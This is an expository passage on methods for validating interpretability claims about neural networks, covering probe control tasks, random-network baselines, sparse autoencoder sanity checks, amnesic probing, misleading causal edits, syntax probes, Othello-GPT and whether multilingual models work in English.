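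Probes raise a similar doubt, because a probe may learn most of the task itself rather than reveal structure already in the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. ELMo's vectors largely identify their words, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A large enough probe could therefore memorise each word's part of speech (*dog* is a noun, *the* is a determiner) and score well without finding any grammatical structure in the vectors.

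Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can memorise words by giving each word a fixed random label. *Dog* might always have label 7 and *the* always label 3. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

A linear probe and a larger probe with a hidden layer both predicted about 97 percent of parts of speech correctly. On the random labels, the linear probe was correct about 71 percent of the time and the larger one about 93 percent, so their selectivities were about 26 and 4 points. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, because it had tens of thousands of weights and a few very common words make up much of any text.

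Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but substantially more selective on its second, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed a refinement that needs no random labels. They measured how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the probe predicts each batch of labels before training on them, and a correct label to which it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

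Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds. One probe guesses the first 100 labels, at 1 bit each, and then gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, at about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. Another probe has to memorise so much that it guesses the first 800 before reaching the same accuracy, for a total of about 830 bits. The first probe needed far fewer examples, which suggests that the information was already in a convenient form in its vectors.

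Tiago Pimentel and others objected in 2020 to preferring weak probes. A network can't add information about a sentence's grammar that the sentence didn't contain. If its vectors preserve the sentence, the best possible probe recovers exactly as much from the vectors as from the words. This seems right, and it means that a probing score measures only how easy the information is to extract. It also suggests that many properties will be easy to extract from any network that preserves its input, trained or not.

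### Random directions and willing readers

The structure can also come from the person reading the examples. BERT's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and a common way to interpret a coordinate is to read the sentences where its value is highest. If these sentences are all about sport, the coordinate seems to represent sport.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and others showed readers such sets of sentences for real coordinates, sets selected the same way for random directions in the representation space, and sets of randomly chosen sentences. The readers reported patterns about as often for random directions as for real coordinates, and much less often for randomly chosen sentences.

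The similarities that readers saw were therefore real, but they were not evidence that a particular coordinate had a meaning of its own. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A coordinate could also seem to represent one thing in questions from the website Quora and something unrelated in Wikipedia, because each collection covers only a narrow part of English.

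Reading only the top examples has another weakness, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates. Suppose a unit is active for pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who looks only at the three pictures that activate the unit will find that "animal" fits all three. They have to look at the bear, monkey and flamingo too to see that "pet" is a better description.

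Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by corrupting the labels. In one test they removed half of the correct labels, as if the description were too narrow, and in another they added extra ones, as if it were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 passed, including correlation and *intersection over union*. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. For the pictures, it gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" ⅔ and "animal" ½.

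### Real structure in an untrained network

The most direct way to test whether training produced a structure is to look for it in an untrained network. Such a network can still preserve a lot of information about its input.

Suppose an untrained network assigns each word a fixed random vector, such as [0.3, −1.2] for *great* and [−0.7, 0.4] for *dull*. If we average the word vectors in each of a thousand film reviews, a probe trained on these averages can learn that reviews whose average includes the vector for *great* are usually favourable. It succeeds because word choice is connected with sentiment, and the network has kept the words distinguishable.

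*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained and random networks as part of its argument for treating explanations as statistical estimates. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of trained BERT much better than guessing. But in a comparison with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, no trained layer was reliably better, though the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

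For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were reliably better than random copies. The information is largely available from the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a layer with random copies therefore separates what the network added from what was already in the input, which a comparison with guessing can't do. A layer that does no better than the random copies may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech.

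The same researchers also tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could predict latitude and longitude from the vectors for place names, which suggested that language models might contain a kind of map. Pythia's word vectors accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates before any layer had processed them. After passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38 percent.

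The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among the random copies. So the layers add something to the map, but most of it was there from the start. That starting point also came from training, because the random copies kept the trained word vectors. Measuring the effect of training as a whole would require copies with random word vectors too.

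### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders might seem less likely to find structure in an untrained network, because they need no labels. A *latent* is a direction that a sparse autoencoder learns, together with the rule for when that direction is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each of several versions of a model:

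- the trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of a word's vector every time the word occurs

To score each latent, they had a language model read text that activated it and write a description. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 means its judgments were no better than chance.

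In the largest model, the trained version's scores overlapped with those of all three untrained versions. Only the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. It was trained, but its input no longer carried information about the words. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the network receives consistent information about words, and much less on whether it has learned to use that information.

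The result was less clear in small models, where the random versions scored lower than the trained one. That agrees with a 2023 finding by researchers at Anthropic that such scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones.

A small example helps explain why a random layer does so little damage. Suppose the input has three topics, with snow in the direction (1, 0), beach in (0, 1) and football in (1, 1). Most texts are about only one topic, so their vectors lie along three lines, which a sparse autoencoder can find. A layer that multiplies every vector by the grid of weights [[2, 1], [1, 1]] changes the three directions to (2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2). A text about the beach with strength 4 moves from (0, 4) to (4, 4), which is 4 times the new beach direction. The vectors for these texts still lie along three lines, one for each topic.

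In general, if a vector is a sum of a few directions, any linear map turns it into a sum of the same number of new directions. Real networks also have non-linear steps, which need not preserve such sums. But in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks with non-linear steps seemed to preserve the pattern and sometimes sharpened it. The networks also produced similar patterns from inputs that had none. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the structure in an untrained language model comes from the text and how much from the random layers.

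One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones: the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. It is zero for a latent that is active only for "bank" and higher for one that is also active for "loan" and "debt". Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was usually lower in the random ones and didn't rise, so their latents mostly stood for one or a few tokens.

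High entropy together with an accurate description suggests that a latent responds to something different words have in common, and this combination was typical of the later layers of trained models. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract concepts, since entropy was also consistently high for the version with fresh noise.

### Random directions inside the tool

A researcher can instead keep the trained network and randomise part of the sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after an experiment on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

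They generated vectors of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to find the directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the vectors but found almost none of the directions (one of the three found only 3). The fourth kind, which always uses a fixed number of latents per vector, found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of real concepts, the fourth kind found 43 percent and the others found between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

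A sparse autoencoder can rebuild vectors fairly well from the wrong directions, because with 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, many different combinations add up to nearly the same vector.

For real vectors nobody knows the right directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted kinds. In one, the directions are random and never change. In another, they start at random and can change only a little. In the third, the patterns that activate the latents are random, though the thresholds are not. Each version still learns everything else. The results below are for one common design on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time:

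| Version | Variation explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well one or five latents predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language Parisians speak.

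Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained versions did significantly better than the restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent, 20 of 30 for editing and all 30 for variation explained. The gaps are often surprisingly small, but Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they say in summary that the restricted versions match the trained ones. They give scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted versions. The version with random directions does well on probing and badly on editing, and the version with nearly random directions does the reverse.

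Latents that stay "near their random start" can still learn a lot. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. If a useful direction is at right angles to the start, a latent of length 1 can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of the useful one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity with the useful direction is then 0.6, compared with a typical similarity of about 0.02 between two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

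But this can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

They also found that ordinary sparse autoencoders make most of their progress before their directions have moved far. After 5 percent of training, one already explained 80 percent of the variation, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they began. If directions stay near a random start, different starts should lead to different directions. Earlier research had found this, so at least some of what a researcher finds with a sparse autoencoder comes from its random start. Biderman and colleagues cite the finding as a reason not to treat a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for the model.

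### Bad tools or bad scores

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Defenders of the method can go further and argue that these scores would miss a real difference between trained and random versions. The score for descriptions, for example, was 0.90 for fully trained latents and 0.88 for the nearly random ones. That score measures accuracy, while Heap and colleagues used the area under a curve. Neither measure was among the five that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so descriptions that are much too broad might raise the scores of both versions.

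A latent's description depends on when the latent is active, not on its direction. The versions with random or nearly random directions still learned when to activate their latents, so we could expect them to score well. The fairer comparison is with random activation patterns, where only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes further evidence that the scores are at fault. In an audit by David Chanin, probing with a single latent was more than 99 percent accurate on artificial data, even for sparse autoencoders whose directions had an average similarity of only 0.56 with the true ones. A score so close to its maximum can hardly distinguish good directions from poor ones. Shi and colleagues also point out that nearly every version, including the fully trained ones, scored about 0.5 on editing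 on the other two layers Korznikov and colleagues studied, so the editing test was informative on only one layer.

There are also tasks where trained networks and trained tools clearly do better. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Adam Karvonen and others trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer that had learned chess from written lists of moves. They tested how well the latents could identify properties of the board, such as which piece is on which square, and how well a set of latents could reconstruct the whole board. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

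| Vectors from | Method | Single properties | Whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Sparse autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Random network | Sparse autoencoder | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Trained network | Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The sparse autoencoders missed much of what the probes found, but what the autoencoders did find was almost absent from the random network. Chess probably differs from the earlier cases because a list of moves doesn't state where every piece is, and working that out requires following the game. Sentiment and parts of speech depend largely on individual words, which a random network preserves.

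Even in chess, some properties were easy to predict without knowing the board. Probes on the random network scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, a special move that becomes less likely to be available as the game goes on. Latents at an early layer of the trained network seemed to reconstruct half the board, with a score of 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares.

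Random directions also did badly in a test that required precise control of a model. Aleksandar Makelov and others used sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the model has to predict who receives the mango. They tried to change its answer by editing only a few latents. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders with random directions were much worse at this than trained ones.

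The critics who say the structure comes from the analyst were therefore right about several popular scores. Accurate descriptions of latents, or a probe that does better than guessing, are not enough alone to show that the network learned anything. But the chess results are hard to attribute to the analyst. The tool, the games and the list of properties were the same for both networks, so the difference must come from the training.

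### Choosing what to randomise

Each control in this section rules out a different explanation, so none can replace another. Random labels show how much a probe can memorise, but a linear probe could pass that test on an untrained network, because the network's random vectors still identify the words. Comparison with a random network shows what training added. It doesn't test whether the analyst would have found an equally neat pattern along another direction in the trained network.

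McCoy and colleagues' comparison with a bag of words controls for word order but provides little evidence about the effect of training. A random network is less necessary for their test on GPT-OSS, because an untrained copy would have no correct answers for the fitted vectors to preserve. It would be more useful as a control for natural language autoencoders. An untrained model's vectors also contain information about the preceding text, so a verbaliser might describe that text and a reconstructor might rebuild the vectors from the description, even though the model had never learned to represent a thought or a plan.

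A structure can pass all these controls and still play no part in the behaviour someone wants to explain. The circle of months in Llama is a likely example. It should disappear if one shuffles the names of the months, and a network with random word vectors should not form it, since the circle comes from how often words appear together in the training text. The circle is therefore a product of training, but Llama doesn't use it to add months.

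## Does the network use the structure, and would another fit as well?

To find out whether a network uses a structure, such as Llama's circle of months, researchers have to intervene by changing something and watching the output. A comparison with random networks or random labels can't show this. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, with a successful probe supporting a claim near the bottom and an intervention required for claims near the top.

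A probe may find information that later layers ignore, or it may rely on something that only correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may be detecting the other. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes for grammatical categories.

A network can even fail to use the answer to its own task. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9 percent of the cases where the model chose the wrong one. There were about 50 possible answers, so chance would be about 2 percent.

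### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT this way in *Amnesic Probing*.

Suppose the first number in a word's vector is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. A linear probe detects this difference, and the researchers set that number to zero in every vector. If the second number also differs slightly between nouns and verbs, a new probe will detect that too. The researchers repeat the procedure until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

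Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They worked on BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94 percent of the time. All the accuracies below are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
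|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest example of information that is present but unused. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a very small sample.

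BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The input in these tests also included the word BERT had to predict, which made the task easy. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. So the boundaries may have helped a little when the word was hidden.

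The first row is much less informative than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and little information could survive that. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing grammatical relations or detailed parts of speech, so there is no evidence from this test that BERT used either.

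They then tried two more precise methods. For each label, *mean projection* removes the direction from the average of the vectors without the label to the average of those with it. *LEACE* provably removes everything a linear probe could find. Both methods removed 41 directions for grammatical relations. This lowered word accuracy from 94.1 percent to 79.5 percent with mean projection and to 86.8 percent with LEACE, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

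BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but the loss is 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. For parts of speech, most of the damage was to predictions of function words such as determiners and conjunctions, while predictions of verbs didn't get worse. This is plausible, since grammar often requires a determiner next but rarely a particular verb.

A removal method can also target the wrong part of a probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to lie. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features closest to the probe's direction, and separately listed the features the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 22 of the top 200 were on both lists.

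Over five runs, removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's true-or-false answer changed that answer 10.5 percent of the time. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed it 5.9 percent of the time, and removing random features changed it 1 percent of the time. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent. Some difference was to be expected because the researchers chose the first group partly for its effect on the answer. The result covers one model and one probe, and supports only the modest conclusion that the features that dominate a probe need not dominate the model's behaviour.

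### Edits that wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a representation can produce the predicted answer by a route the network does not normally take. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence that the network uses the structure than it seems.

Their smallest example is a network that stores its input x in three units as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third unit.

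An input of 1 sets the units to (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 sets them to (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit's value from the second case into the first gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should.

Suppose a researcher instead copies along the diagonal between the first two units. The two vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the intended output, even though the edit didn't change the unit that carries the signal. The edit used the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which had been dormant but affects the output.

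Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to*, which should end with *Mary*. They searched one component of a middle layer for a direction that records which name came first. Copying along the best direction removed 47 percent of the model's preference for the right name, but copying the component's entire vector increased that preference by 8 percent.

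This component has 3,072 numbers inside but passes on only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction in those dimensions, its effect fell from 47 to 13.5 percent. The same change made little difference to a direction they found in the model's main vector, which reversed the preference on average both before and after.

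In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test could reject correct directions too. In the three-unit network, part of the third unit's direction also lies where it can't affect the output. They calculated that copying along the rest of that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even the right unit as an illusion.

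Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as copying along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. But the diagonal also passes after rescaling, so the test still can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in such a simple case, since rotating the three units makes the two directions swap roles.

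The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. The suspect direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a network often combines several components, so shifting the model's preference halfway matters even if its answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues would treat any confirmed cases as interesting facts about how networks spread information over many units.

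The best evidence of whether the network relies on a direction comes from comparing copying that direction with copying the whole component. If copying the direction has a large effect and copying the whole component has none, the direction works only because the edit separates it from activity that normally accompanies it. Such an edit may help control the network, but it doesn't show how the network normally produces its answer.

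### How often edits mislead

Edits often create vectors that the network would never produce on its own. In the earlier example of the seasons, spring was [1, 0] and summer was [0, 1]. Copying spring's first number into summer gives [1, 1], which lies outside the circle and stands for no season. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost any shape, copying single coordinates must eventually produce a vector outside it. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural vectors in real networks.

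This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it matters if the unnatural vector activates a unit that is otherwise inactive, as in the three-unit network. Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell these cases apart.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the problem testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off then showed which edits had depended on them.

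In one task, a sentence such as *The king from Paris said that* should continue with *he*, and the edit should change this to *she*. Liu and Chen used a standard search for the direction that best changes the answer. With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits worked mainly through the pathway. For a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from almost none to 76 percent.

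Rejecting edited vectors that are too far from natural ones would have been a poor check on the task with *he* and *she*, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than genuine edits were. A better check was to hold each later unit within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measure how much of the edit's effect disappeared.

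In the unmodified models, this check found that at most 0.8 percent of successful edits by the usual methods depended heavily on abnormal activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions, where the check flagged about 30 percent of the successful edits to verbs. The check caught most of the planted pathways that pushed single units out of their normal range, but almost none where only the combination of unit activities was unusual.

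Hidden pathways are easy to exploit where they exist, but there is little evidence so far that ordinary edits rely on them. The risk of exploiting one is greatest when researchers search for whatever produces the desired answer. McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to the network's vectors before testing any edits, which lowers this risk. Their edits could still create unnatural vectors, so a check like Liu and Chen's would be useful.

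### Trees, word order and meaning

Even if a network uses the information in a structure, another structure may describe that information equally well. Syntax trees are a good example.

A *dependency tree* links each word to the word it depends on. In *cats chase dogs*, both nouns depend on the verb, so *cats* is one link from *chase* and two from *dogs*. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) asked whether distances between vectors match these distances in the tree. Their probe learns a linear map B that makes

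‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖²

as close as possible to the number of links between two words, where h₁ and h₂ are the words' vectors. The formula gives a squared distance.

Suppose *cats* is [1, 0, 5], *chase* is [0, 0, 2] and *dogs* is [0, 1, 7]. The squared distance between *cats* and *chase* is 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, which doesn't match the tree. But if B drops the third number, the vectors become [1, 0], [0, 0] and [0, 1]. The squared distance is now 1 from *chase* to each noun and 1 + 1 = 2 between the nouns, as in the tree.

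Without squaring, the nouns would be only 1.41 apart. They could be 2 apart if they lay on opposite sides of the verb, but this wouldn't work for a verb with three dependents, because each would have to be directly opposite the other two. With squared distances, each dependent can have its own direction.

When Hewitt and Manning built trees from the distances in a large BERT model, about 82 percent of the links were correct. The figure was about 60 percent for a network with random layers and about 49 percent for trees that link each word to the next.

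Word order is a serious alternative explanation. In *cats chase dogs*, counting places in the sentence gives the same distances as the tree (1, 1 and 2). The distances differ in *cats near the door chase dogs*, where *cats* is one link from *chase* in the tree but four places away in the sentence. BERT scored well above what word order alone could achieve, so its vectors contained more than word positions.

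Meaning could also explain a probe's success. A probe might connect *cats* with *chase* because cats are the kind of thing that chases, without using any grammar. To test this, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense ones. They replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, as in *the florps blicked the dax*, where an English speaker can still tell which word is the verb.

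The probes did worse on nonsense for every model tested. One kind of probe lost an average of 15.4 percentage points. The probes still beat simple baselines in most cases, but by much less. For BERT, one probe's lead fell by 53 percent.

The ordinary scores therefore seem to have reflected a good deal of meaning as well as syntax. The drop may exaggerate how much, because invented words are strange input and the model may analyse them badly for other reasons. The scores still stayed above the baselines, which is good evidence of some syntactic structure.

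Neither experiment shows that BERT uses the tree. Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy (2021) tested this by changing vectors until a probe decoded a different syntactic structure from them, then checking whether the model's predictions changed. They found evidence that some models based on BERT use distances like those in a tree. This is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' finding that word order fitted the vectors for periods better than syntactic roles did, because a model could use a tree in the vectors for individual words and keep a plain list in the vector for the period.

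### Whose disc is it?

An accurate description of a system can still hide a simple structure inside it. In work published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers never showed the network a board, but it learned to make legal moves almost without error.

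Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only about 2 percent of the time, and editing the board state that these probes decoded changed the network's moves to fit the edited board. These results suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

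In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were right more than 99 percent of the time, and simply adding a direction to the vector could change the owner of a disc.

A small calculation shows why the labels mattered so much. Suppose the network stores the owner as 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn as 1 for black and −1 for white. A disc is black in two cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white in the other two, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe calculates a × owner + b × turn + c. Its scores for the two black cases add up to 2c, as do its scores for the two white cases, so no choice of a, b and c can make both black scores positive and both white scores negative.

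Either description gives the whole board if we know whose turn it is, but the one using "mine" and "yours" is much closer to what the network stores. This makes sense because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, so a single rule about "mine" and "yours" works for both players, while describing the board by colour would require separate rules for black and white.

Researchers who allowed only linear probes for colours would have missed the board, while those who allowed more complicated probes found it but misjudged how the network stored it. This supports Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's warning that familiar concepts can mislead. But the concepts that corrected the mistake, "mine" and "yours", were also familiar, so researchers didn't need a concept that people lacked.

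The board may also contain more detail than the network relies on. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output whole boards. When such a network got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A third description, in which the network mainly tracks what matters for the next move, might therefore explain some of its behaviour better than either set of labels.

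### Do multilingual models think in English?

A language model's last step compares its final vector with a vector for every token, and the tokens that match best get the highest probability. Researchers can apply the same step to a vector from a middle layer, a method called the *logit lens*. Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*

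The model had to do tasks such as translating the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the early layers, the lens showed nothing meaningful. In the middle layers, it often gave high probability to the English word *flower*, even though the task involved only French and Chinese. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last layers.

When Llama translates French into Chinese, its middle layers may contain concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Wendler and colleagues preferred this explanation to the idea that Llama translates the French into English, processes it in English, and then translates the result into Chinese.

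The lens can't distinguish these explanations, because it has to express every vector in tokens. Suppose the middle vector is [5, 0], where the first number stands for the concept of a flower and the second for an instruction to write Chinese. The English token for flower is [1, 0] and the Chinese one is [0.6, 0.8]. The lens scores each token by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. English scores 5 and Chinese 3, so the lens shows *flower*, although nothing in the vector represents English. If later layers change the vector to [5, 6], English still scores 5 but Chinese scores 3 + 4.8 = 7.8, so the lens shows the Chinese token.

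Clément Dumas, Wendler and others later tried to separate the two explanations in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by copying vectors between translation prompts. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. They also replaced a vector with the average of the vectors for the same concept in several languages, and the model's translations improved. This makes sense if the average keeps what the languages share, but it would be surprising if the vector contained a word from one particular language, because averaging should blur that word.

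Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same internal features, along with some specific to each language. But the shared features were more directly connected to English words, so English was still a kind of default.

Other results give English a special role too. Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar (2025) found that directions calculated from English text were better at steering a model's output, even when the model was reading and writing another language. But the default language depends on the training data. Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on much more Japanese showed both Japanese and English words in their middle layers.

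The evidence fits a shared set of concepts that models like Llama arrange under strong influence from English, but it doesn't show that the models contain English sentences. This influence could matter in practice, for instance if the arrangement loses distinctions that English doesn't make.

### Choosing between rivals

The disputes about trees, Othello and English all began with a structure that fitted, and progress came when someone compared that structure with a rival. Researchers could make this comparison from the start by writing down at least two correspondences before they look at the results, and allowing each the same kind of map with the same number of adjustable parameters. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the one they favour until it fits best.

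Rival explanations can be compared by simplicity. In Othello, both sets of labels gave accurate probes, but "mine" and "yours" needed only a linear probe. The many small circuits for XOR showed that simplicity can't decide every case, so rival explanations should also be tested on cases that the researchers didn't use to fit them. Nonsense sentences provided such a test for syntax because they combine familiar grammar with unfamiliar words. McCoy and colleagues' withheld pairs of words and roles provide another.

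Edits are most informative when rival explanations predict different results. If Othello-GPT stores each disc's colour, the change that turns a white disc black should be the same whoever is about to move. If it stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, the change that makes a disc black on black's turn should make it white on white's turn. McCoy and colleagues' edits to *popular* met this condition, since explanations based on word order and on grammar predicted different outcomes. Researchers should also check that a successful edit doesn't depend on abnormal activity later in the network.

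One could test the claim about English in the same way. The French words *banque* (a financial bank) and *rive* (a riverbank) can both be translated as "bank" in English. Suppose a model is translating *banque* into Spanish, and a researcher replaces its middle-layer vector with the one for *rive*. If the middle layers contain only the English word, the replacement should make little difference, and the model should often confuse the two words anyway. If they contain concepts, the answer should change from *banco* to *orilla*. The model might also store the English word together with its intended sense, but that sense would then function as a concept, and calling it English would add very little.
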